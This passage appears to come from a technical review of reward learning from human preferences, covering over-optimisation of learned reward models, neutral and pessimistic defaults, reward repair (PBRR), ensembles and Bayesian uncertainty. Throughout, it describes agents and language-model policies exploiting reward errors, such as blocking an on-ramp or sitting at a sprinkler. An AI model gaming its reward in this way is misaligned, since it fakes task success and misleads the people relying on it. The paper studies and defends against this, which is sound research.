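Other designers choose the sign deliberately. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) learns rewards from preferences and, for a task where the end of an episode usually means success, constrains every reward to be at most zero. A "neutral" zero would then be the highest reward available. To test for an accidental bias toward long or short episodes, *DERAIL* (2020) provides two tiny environments in which the agent can move back and forth between two states or end the episode. Every step earns +1 in one environment and −1 in the other, so a biased learning method will do well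 in one and badly in the other.

A per-step score of zero thus makes behaviour without comparison data exactly as good as stopping. If the steps people have judged average −0.4, both score better than carrying on with the task.

### The best of many neutral guesses

No method discussed so far holds a neural network's scores for unsupported options at exactly zero. At best, a designer might get scores that average zero, but a policy selects for the highest score rather than the average. Suppose the scores of unsupported options are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The table gives the average of the highest score.

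| Unsupported options searched | Average highest score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5s |
| 100 | 2.5s |
| 1,000 | 3.2s |
| 10,000 | 3.9s |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9s |

(The approximation $s\sqrt{2\ln n}$, common in theoretical work, gives $3.7s$ for 1,000 options, which is somewhat too high.)

If $s = 0.5$ and the best compared option scores 1.5, there is a 74% chance that at least one of 1,000 unsupported options scores higher. If the scatter has nothing to do with quality, the highest-scoring unsupported option is on average no better than a random one. Reducing $s$ helps much more than limiting the search. Halving $s$ halves the highest unsupported score, while cutting the search from 1,000 options to 100 lowers it by less than a quarter.

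Even when scores partly track quality, a thorough search for the highest-scoring candidate can return a bad one. Suppose half of 1,000 candidates are sensible answers with a true value of +1, and the model's scores for them average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other half are gibberish with a true value of −1, and their scores average a neutral 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If one candidate is drawn at random from each half, the sensible one scores higher 81% of the time. But the top score averages about 2.5 among the 500 sensible answers and about 3.0 among the 500 pieces of gibberish, so the search usually returns gibberish.

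### Over-optimisation in experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this with GPT-3 models. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of these, then optimised against the smaller models using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

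They tracked the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its start. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, and the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are now fitted constants. The score rises, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. More data and larger reward models both gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance.

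Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal noise can't explain the fall. If a score is the true reward plus such noise, selecting for high scores still selects for true reward, only less efficiently. If the reward and noise have equal variance, half of any gain in score is a gain in true reward. They therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution, such as answers so long that length no longer correlates with quality.

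Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out in *Whether or Where?* which errors make best-of-$n$ perform worse as candidates are added, assuming true rewards lie within a limited range. With normal errors, best-of-$n$ keeps improving. Errors with exponential tails make it plateau. With heavier tails, the very highest scores are unrelated to quality, and the selected response ends up no better than a random one. Selection can do worse than random if the errors are largest for the worst responses, as in the gibberish example. In one simulated case of this kind, performance fell with more candidates even though the rank accuracy was 0.83.

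Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare on real responses. They tested 65 combinations of task and reward model with 32 responses per prompt, and all the failures were in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers per problem, one reward model failed on mathematics only when they showed it the answer without the question. In that case, its accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. When they masked the question but kept the usual format, the drop almost vanished, so the unfamiliar format probably caused more of it than the missing information did.

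Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, report much larger failures. With a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at 512 candidates on school mathematics, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Gui and colleagues saw no such fall on the same school mathematics with four other reward models and up to 256 candidates. How far a policy can safely search evidently depends heavily on the reward model.

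It also depends on the amount of comparison data. Gao and colleagues couldn't describe this relationship cleanly, and Aouad and colleagues revisited it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-$n$ reached grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Leaving aside the fitted constant, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak by only about 40%. Their theory implies that the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons would justify searching between three and ten times as many candidates.

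Starting rewards at zero doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines DPO and related methods, whose implicit rewards all start at zero. Gao and colleagues' formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods well when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score.

### Rewards that fail a new policy

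A policy can do well during reward learning because it never visits the places where the reward model is wrong. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this by freezing each finished reward model and training a new policy on it from scratch.

McKinney and colleagues used 2,000 synthetic comparisons in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons. Raising its total training from 1 million to 8 million steps improved the original policy, but new policies trained with the resulting reward model did worse. The comparisons from the longer runs were mostly between good clips. The researchers suggest that the reward model therefore learned little about the poor behaviour a new policy starts with.

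A 20-by-20 grid world shows the errors directly. A wall with a narrow gap divides the grid into an inside half, where the agent earns reward, and an outside half. Because the original policies stayed inside, few comparisons covered the outside, and some reward models gave outside cells higher rewards than any inside cell. Some of the new policies did better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

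These networks received each cell as a separate input, as a reward table would. If no comparison included a cell, its first-layer weights never got a gradient and kept their random starting values. Later layers, which training had changed, then turned those values into the cell's score. Starting the first-layer weights at zero would have given all such cells the same score, though not necessarily a neutral one.

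Averaging five reward models removed the failures, so every new policy did at least as well as the original, which agrees with the best-of-many calculation. If the five models' errors are independent, averaging cuts their standard deviation from $s$ to $0.45s$, and the highest of 1,000 spurious scores from $3.2s$ to about $1.4s$. McKinney and colleagues caution that their environments are simple. In a smaller grid, longer training didn't harm the new policies.

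### Neutral, pessimistic and optimistic defaults

A designer who can set the default score for unseen options must choose whether to make it neutral, low or high. The table shows what a policy that picks the highest-scoring option would do under each default.

| Score of unseen options | Best known option scores +1 | Best known option scores −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic (−2) | Keeps the known option | Keeps the known option |
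| Neutral (0) | Keeps the known option | Tries an unseen option |
| Optimistic (+2) | Tries an unseen option | Tries an unseen option |

With a neutral default, a policy tries unfamiliar options only when the known ones are poor. The default therefore acts like a pessimistic one when a good option is known and like an optimistic one otherwise. This is reasonable if unseen options are about average and a bad one does no lasting harm. A neutral default also needs no estimate of uncertainty, while the other two need one to treat a slightly unfamiliar option differently from a completely strange one.

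The case for pessimism is strongest when the data are fixed. Yu and colleagues argue that an agent exploring a new environment should seek out unfamiliar states because it will learn from them, whereas a system choosing responses with a finished reward model should avoid them because it can't learn from its mistakes. Pessimism also offsets the inflation that comes from picking the highest score. If unsupported scores scatter around zero with standard deviation $s$, subtracting $3.2s$ from each brings the best of 1,000 back to zero on average. However, a pessimistic policy will pass over good options that nobody has compared, and fixed data give it no way to correct this.

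If the agent can ask for more comparisons, a high default can help it find better options. Suppose the best known option scores +1 and an unseen one is truly worth +3. Under a neutral or pessimistic default, a policy that takes the highest score never tries the unseen option, so it never gets compared. An optimistic policy tries it, people compare it, and its score becomes more accurate whether the option is good or bad. Gao and colleagues estimate that, in reinforcement learning, collecting fresh comparisons in $k$ rounds instead of one would raise the final gold score by $\beta d \ln k$ if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stayed the same in every round.

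A language model samples varied responses, so unseen ones reach the annotators even if their predicted rewards are neutral rather than optimistic. But later comparisons don't always correct an early mistake. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model for 200 epochs before the agent began to learn, to reduce the chance that the agent would irreversibly learn a bad policy from an untrained reward model.

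The risk of trying an option matters too. An annotator can read a strange answer without anyone acting on it, but a robot can't safely enter lava to find out what happens. A designer can use two scores for the same option, a high one for choosing what to show people and a low one for choosing what to do. The robot would then stay off the lava and ask about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest something close to this, using the robot's uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions.

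## Methods that set unsupported predictions on purpose

To give a particular score to behaviour that nobody has compared, a designer can change the loss, the model or the data. Researchers have tried all three, but most of their methods directly affect only the scores of behaviour that people have compared. The scores of all other behaviour still depend on how the network extrapolates.

### Centring the scores

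The cheapest change is an extra term in the loss that pulls the average score towards zero. Hong and colleagues call their version batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation. For each batch of $n$ comparisons, they add to the Bradley–Terry loss the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i,y_{i,w})+r(x_i,y_{i,l})\big]\right)^2,$$

which is $\lambda$ times the square of the batch's average score.

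Hong and colleagues wanted to limit extreme scores. A reward is the product of the length of the head's weight vector, the length of the hidden representation, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The head's length hardly changes during training, so the model widens its margins partly by lengthening the representations, and their lengths vary more and more between responses. Hong and colleagues attribute poor rankings on unfamiliar responses to this variation. With the penalty, the lengths varied much less and covered about the same range on familiar and unfamiliar responses.

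It isn't obvious why the penalty has this effect. Differentiating the formula gives every score in the batch the same gradient, $\lambda/n$ times the batch average. If a batch contains only two scores, +10 and −10, the average is zero and the penalty changes neither. The paper instead gives a gradient proportional to each response's own score, which would shrink the largest scores most.

The penalty can, however, reduce differences between prompts. If $\mu$ is the overall mean score and $v$ is the variance of the pairs' average scores, the expected squared average of a random batch of $n$ comparisons is $\mu^2 + v/n$. Training therefore pulls pairs from different prompts towards the same average score, although with 100 comparisons per batch $v$ has a weight of only 1/100. This affects the constant for each prompt that comparisons don't determine, but doesn't directly affect the margins.

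The measured benefits are mixed. Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 rows with responses from 17 language models, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the judge. Kendall's τ, which here measures how well an ordinary reward model's rankings agreed with the judge's, fell from 0.705 to 0.587 on new prompts when the responses came from four new language models. If there were no ties, they agreed on about 79% of pairs instead of 85%. Reward models with the penalty agreed best with the judge on every combination of familiar and new prompts and responses.

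A second experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model and RM-Bench, a test with pairs of graded difficulty.

| Penalty strength λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

A stronger penalty improved accuracy on hard pairs and lowered it on easy ones, so overall accuracy barely changed. Hong and colleagues argue that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts a policy's quality. A policy trained with the reward model that had a 0.001 penalty wrote answers about 40% shorter than one trained with the unpenalised model, and its length-adjusted win rate on an automatic test was 9.0%, compared with 8.4%. Another team published the unpenalised model, so other differences in training may have contributed to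 these results.

Centring could make scores on unfamiliar inputs more neutral. A plain comparison loss is the same whatever constant score a model gives, but adding the centring penalty makes zero the only optimal constant. The image networks of Kang and colleagues tended to return to their optimal constant on unfamiliar inputs. If a reward model did the same, centring would make its scores on those inputs neutral.

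However, a network can also centre its training scores on zero by changing its output bias, which shifts every other score by the same amount. In the earlier network with one hidden unit, the compared options scored 3.06 and 0, and an input that sent no signal to the unit scored 0.61. Lowering the output bias by 1.53 centres the compared pair but moves the other input to −0.92, further from zero. Hong and colleagues measured rankings and representation lengths on ordinary answers from other language models, so their results don't show which of these effects is larger far from the data.

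Another loss pushes the reward of every preferred response above zero and the reward of every rejected response below zero. If a model gives every response the same reward, this loss is also lowest only when that reward is zero. But reward models trained with it ranked responses less accurately than those trained with the plain loss.

### Correcting a reward that someone has written

People can often write a rough reward by hand. A designer can keep this reward and learn only a correction to it. A neutral prediction then means no correction, so the agent gets the hand-written reward unchanged.

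Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe such a method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). The reward for a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s'),$$

where $\hat r_{\text{proxy}}$ is the written reward and $g$ is a learned correction. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward and collect complete runs from it. They then compare these runs with runs from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations, and refit $g$ on all the comparisons so far.

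Two penalties keep the corrections small. Let $D^+$ contain the comparisons that the written reward already ranks correctly and $D^-$ the rest. With $g(\tau)$ for the total correction along a run $\tau$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\operatorname*{mean}_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\operatorname*{mean}_{D^-}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big],$$

where $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual comparison loss. The $D^+$ penalty discourages corrections to either run if the written reward already ranks them correctly. The $D^-$ penalty discourages raising the preferred run, so the network corrects a wrong ranking mainly by lowering the rejected one.

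The choice of which run to correct affects how options that nobody has compared are ranked. Suppose the written reward scores option A at 1, option B at 3 and option C at 2. A person prefers A to B, and training stops when A leads B by 1. The plain loss would typically split the change between them, leaving A at 2.5 and B at 1.5, so A outranks C. With a strong $D^-$ penalty, A stays at 1 and B drops to 0. C keeps its written score of 2, so it ranks first and the agent tries it next.

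Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR in four simulated environments whose written rewards have known faults.

| Task | Fault in the written reward | What an agent learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic lockdowns | Omits the political cost of restrictions | Keeps restrictions high when few people are infected |
| Giving insulin to a patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
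| Driving a fleet of cars onto a highway | Rewards average speed | Blocks the on-ramp so that other cars can't join |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there |

A program generated the preferences from the true reward, and each result averages three seeds. After two updates, PBRR did better than every alternative in three of the environments and matched the best in traffic. By the end, it matched or beat all of them in every environment. Removing both penalties made returns lower and less stable in all four environments. Removing only one penalty hurt results only in the pandemic task, where the $D^+$ penalty mattered more, and the insulin task, where the $D^-$ penalty mattered more.

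In the grid world, the reference policy waters only three tomatoes, but early on its runs usually beat those of an agent sitting at the sprinkler. Without the penalties, the loss therefore raises the reward for the reference policy's steps, and the agent copies them instead of finding the other tomatoes.

PBRR's algorithm begins by setting $g$ to zero everywhere, which seems close to the original proposal. But the neural version re-initialises the network's weights in every round, and the paper describes no step that makes the new network output zero. The researchers used weight decay for traffic and the grid world but not for the pandemic and insulin tasks, choosing by the loss on held-out comparisons. The method worked with and without weight decay.

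The penalties apply only to runs that someone has compared. They also apply to sums, so a correction of +5 at one step and −5 at another can cancel. For a step outside the compared runs, $g$ depends on the network's initial weights and on extrapolation, as an ordinary reward model's score does. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired rewards, and these were near-optimal in the pandemic, traffic and insulin tasks. Performance in the insulin task eventually got worse with much longer training.

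Even a perfectly neutral $g$ would leave undiscovered faults in place. PBRR is good at finding behaviour that the written reward overrates, because the agent seeks it out and people then see it. Underrated behaviour is harder to find. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct an example in which the agent settles on an option that beats the reference policy but isn't the best. Every further comparison agrees with the written reward, so PBRR makes no correction. When they made the written reward penalise visits to a third of the tomatoes, PBRR still reached near-optimal performance but needed more comparisons.

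The residual reward models of Cao and colleagues also add a learned correction to a given reward. Their derivation includes a squared penalty on the correction, but in practice they pass the correction through a tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1. They also scale the given reward to a standard deviation of about 1. Unlike the PBRR penalties, the tanh limit holds for every input, including those no comparison covers.

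Even with the limit, the correction can raise or lower an unsupported step's reward by almost a full standard deviation, so it isn't neutral. The limit also keeps the correction from fixing large errors. If the scaled reward is 3 for the sprinkler and 1 for a real tomato, the largest corrections bring both to about 2, with the sprinkler still slightly ahead.

Cao and colleagues ran experiments on eight simulated tasks with ten seeds each. The given rewards came from simple heuristics, a language model or demonstrations, and all three versions learned faster than PEBBLE, which starts without one. On a button-pressing task, fine-tuning a reward learned from demonstrations stalled at 20% success, while keeping that reward fixed and adding a correction reached 100%.

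The method did poorly when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried it in the tomato grid. The agent went straight to the sprinkler, and the comparisons covered only its own runs. Runs that passed more tomatoes on the way won the comparisons, so the correction raised the reward around that route and the agent never explored the upper half of the grid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the method succeeded on robots because the given rewards already led to useful behaviour.

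### Staying near the data

A designer can make the policy avoid behaviour with unsupported scores instead of correcting the scores. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) does this without a separate reward model. It assumes that people judge a segment by how close its actions are to optimal, rather than by its total reward. Under a standard form of reinforcement learning that favours varied behaviour, an action's advantage (its value relative to the optimal policy's value in that state) equals $\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $\alpha$ a constant. The method therefore fits the policy's log-probabilities directly to the comparisons.

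Writing each comparison as a vector $x_i$ shows which policies fit the data equally well. The vector has one entry for every state-action pair, positive if the pair occurs in the preferred segment, negative if it occurs in the rejected one, and zero if it occurs in neither. The loss depends on the policy only through the products $x_i\cdot\log\pi$. If a vector $v$ satisfies $x_i\cdot v=0$ for every comparison, it lies in the null space of the data, and replacing $\log\pi$ with $\log\pi+v$ leaves the loss unchanged. The new probabilities must still sum to one in each state, but many choices of $v$ usually meet this condition.

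Suppose an agent has four actions in one state, and a person has preferred action A to action B. Two policies that both make A three times as likely as B have the same loss when $\alpha=1$.

| Policy | A (preferred) | B (rejected) | C (unseen) | D (unseen) | Plain loss | Loss with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays near the data | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Leaves the data | 3% | 1% | 48% | 48% | 0.29 | 1.47 |

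The last column uses the conservative regulariser of Hejna and colleagues, which multiplies the rejected segment's total log-probability by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. For a single action, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\alpha\log\pi(A)-\alpha\lambda\log\pi(B)\big).$$

If the probabilities of A and B both shrink by a factor $k$, the quantity in brackets falls by $\alpha(1-\lambda)\ln k$ and the loss rises. Training therefore favours policies that keep probability on actions in the data.

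This default is pessimistic rather than neutral. It has no direct effect in states that appear in no comparison, where the policy depends on pretraining and shared weights. On robot manipulation tasks with image inputs, contrastive preference learning matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning and ran 1.6 times as fast. With denser comparisons, it did better on five of six tasks. These results are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the regulariser contributed.

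Language-model training more often penalises distance from a reference policy, which works well only if the reference is good. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested such a penalty with the written reward in their four environments. PBRR did better, even though they used the true reward to choose the penalty's distance measure and strength. When the reference policy is poor, a strong penalty keeps the agent's performance poor, and a weak one lets the agent exploit the reward's faults.

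Behaviour-supported policy optimisation, published in 2025, penalises unsupported behaviour more selectively. It estimates which next tokens are likely in the reward model's training responses. During reinforcement learning, it assigns low values to tokens outside that set and leaves the other values unchanged. The method depends on the accuracy of that estimate, and a response made of likely tokens can still be a bad answer to a new prompt.

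PARS, a 2025 algorithm for learning from fixed data, aims to keep value functions, which predict the total future reward after an action, from extrapolating in a straight line. Suppose a robot can choose any action between −1 and 1, the data cover only −0.2 to 0.2, and the predicted value rises from 0 to 1 over that range. Extending that line would give a value of 3 at an action of 1. PARS trains the network to give low values to impossible actions, those below −1 or above 1, which makes the prediction more likely to bend down somewhere outside the data. It also uses larger rewards and layer normalisation.

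A reward model for a robot could use the same method, since giving impossible actions a low score can't rule out good behaviour. The designer still wouldn't control where the predicted reward starts to fall. The method is harder to apply to text, because a language model can produce any string of tokens, which leaves no impossible outputs to label.

### Representing uncertainty

If a reward model also outputs an uncertainty estimate, the designer can decide separately how to treat unsupported options. A common way to get this estimate is to train an ensemble of reward models and use their disagreement as the uncertainty. A cautious score is then the ensemble's mean prediction minus a multiple of its standard deviation.

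Starting every reward model in an ensemble at zero can remove the disagreement that signals uncertainty. In a reward table, an option that was never compared stays at zero in every member, so the ensemble appears completely certain about an option for which it has no data. Weight decay has a similar effect in a linear model. The penalised loss has only one minimum, so members trained on the same data for long enough reach the same weights wherever they started. Giving each member a different sample of the comparisons creates some disagreement, but not about a table entry that was never compared.

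Randomised prior functions restore the disagreement. Member $k$ of the ensemble predicts

$$r_k(x) = f_k(x) + p_k(x),$$

where training changes $f_k$ but $p_k$ is a random function that stays fixed. Near the data, $f_k$ learns to compensate for $p_k$. In a table, $f_k$ stays at zero for an uncompared option, so the members' scores differ as much as their random functions do. If those have a standard deviation of 3.2, matching the earlier prior with $\lambda=0.1$, the mean of five members typically misses zero by about 1.4. The designer gets a warning about the option, but has to give up an exactly neutral score.

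Members of an ensemble can also agree and be wrong. In the linear example with cited sources, both features got a weight of about 1.06, and C, the unseen wrong answer with five sources, scored highest. Suppose each member starts from small random weights and ends with weights of $1.06+d$ and $1.06-d$, where $d$ has a standard deviation of 0.1 across members. All members then score A at 2.1, and their scores for C average 5.3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting two standard deviations leaves C at 4.3, still far above A.

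The members agree because they have the same features, the same comparison and nearly the same starting weights. Training more of them would only give a more precise measure of this agreement. If annotators consistently prefer long answers, collecting more of their judgements makes the members agree even more closely in rewarding length. Language reward models that use the same pretrained backbone have another source of shared error. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles generalised better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking, because some errors appeared in every member.

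A Bayesian reward model instead keeps a probability distribution over its weights. For a linear model with a Gaussian approximation, the distribution has a mean and a precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance and starts as $\lambda I$. Each comparison with feature difference $\delta$ and predicted probability $p$ adds

$$p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^{\mathsf T}$$

to the precision. The model therefore becomes more certain along directions that people have compared and stays uncertain along the others. For C, this gave the standard deviation of 13 in the earlier example, far more than the ensemble's 0.5.

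A designer who uses the uncertainty must still choose a reference point, and that choice can change which answer ranks first, just as it determined the action of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cautious robot. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers C to about −21, but it also lowers the approved answer A to −3. The rejected answer B then ranks first, because its features are all zero and give it a score of 0 with no uncertainty. If the designer instead measures every reward relative to A, then A scores 0, B about −7 and C about −21.

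The size of the matrix limits how much of a network this approach can cover. A head with 4,096 weights needs a matrix of about 17 million entries, which is manageable, but a billion weights would need $10^{18}$. A designer can restrict the Bayesian part to the head and treat the backbone's features as fixed, but the model's uncertainty estimates then won't reflect any problem in those features. For example, the model will be confident about a strange response if the backbone represents it much like a familiar one.

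PBRR shows that uncertainty is hard to use in practice. One version measures uncertainty with a matrix of this kind and falls back on the most uncertain pair of policies when the usual comparison would provide too little information. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove performance guarantees for this version with linear rewards, but they turned the uncertainty part off in their experiments because finding all the policies that might still be optimal is intractable for complex, non-linear rewards.

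### Adding comparisons where they are missing

The most direct remedy is to collect the missing evidence, and even a little can help a lot if the designer chooses it well. The table shows the effect of adding one judgement at a time to the example with cited sources, with $\lambda$ kept at 0.1.

| Judgements | A (correct, one source) | B (wrong, no sources) | C (wrong, five sources) |
|---|---|---|---|
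| A preferred to B | 2.1 | 0 | 5.3 |
| A preferred to B, twice | 2.6 | 0 | 6.6 |
| A preferred to B, and A to C | 1.7 | 0 | −1.3 |
| A preferred to B, and B tied with C | 1.6 | 0 | 0.1 |

Repeating the first comparison raises the wrong answer's score further. Comparing A with C shows that citing more sources doesn't make up for being wrong, and C's score drops below the other two. In a model with shared features, one comparison can correct the scores of all options with the same misleading feature.

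The PBRR experiments give some support for using comparisons to link different kinds of behaviour. In the grid world, each round compared each of 19 runs from the current policy with each of 19 runs from the reference policy. The resulting 361 comparisons connected all 38 runs in one group. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced half of the comparisons with pairs from the current policy alone, early performance fell in the grid world and the pandemic task, and later performance fell in the insulin task. However, this mix eventually gave better results in the pandemic task, so comparisons within one kind of behaviour can also be useful.

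Even a reference policy with random weights gave largely the same results, apparently because its behaviour covered states and actions that the trained policy missed.

Choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement was less reliable. The method used five reward models and selected the pairs whose predicted preferences varied most between them. In the tomato grid, its performance rose and fell as comparisons accumulated. After 1,800 comparisons, it had learned to reward every visit to a tomato instead of only the first, so the agent stayed at one tomato. Runs that visited more tomatoes had always won their comparisons, so the data supported this mistake.

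Ranking pairs by disagreement is also limited to the pairs available, so it can't collect comparisons about a part of the grid that no run enters. Extra exploration produces more varied runs, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that it helps little where most behaviour is bad. For example, most ways of giving insulin harm the patient, and comparing two harmful treatments shows little about what a good one looks like.

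Synthetic comparisons cost less than human ones because a program supplies the labels. A designer might pair good answers with scrambled copies, or with good answers to other prompts, and mark the originals as preferred. This gives the model evidence about text that people would rarely be asked to judge. Like Muslimani and Taylor's zero labels for random behaviour, this method works only if the labels are right. A polite request for more detail may suit many prompts, so marking it as worse whenever it comes from another conversation would teach the model something false. The model may also learn to recognise one way of scrambling and still give high scores to other nonsense.

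Ties let a designer aim for a specific level, because the loss for a tie is smallest when the margin is zero. In the table, the tie with B moved C from 5.3 to 0.1. To set a neutral level directly, a designer could sample responses from the policy and label each one as tied with an imaginary option whose score is fixed at zero. This is the same method as the imaginary opponent in Whelan's sports rankings, because one win and one loss against that opponent have the same effect as two ties. The added ties act on exactly the unsupported responses that the policy produces, and the designer can repeat the process as the policy changes.

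A tie means that two options are equally good, which is different from having no evidence about them. If a designer labelled both "hope" and "murderers" as tied with zero, the reward models that Christian and colleagues tested would learn to ignore a difference they had already got right.
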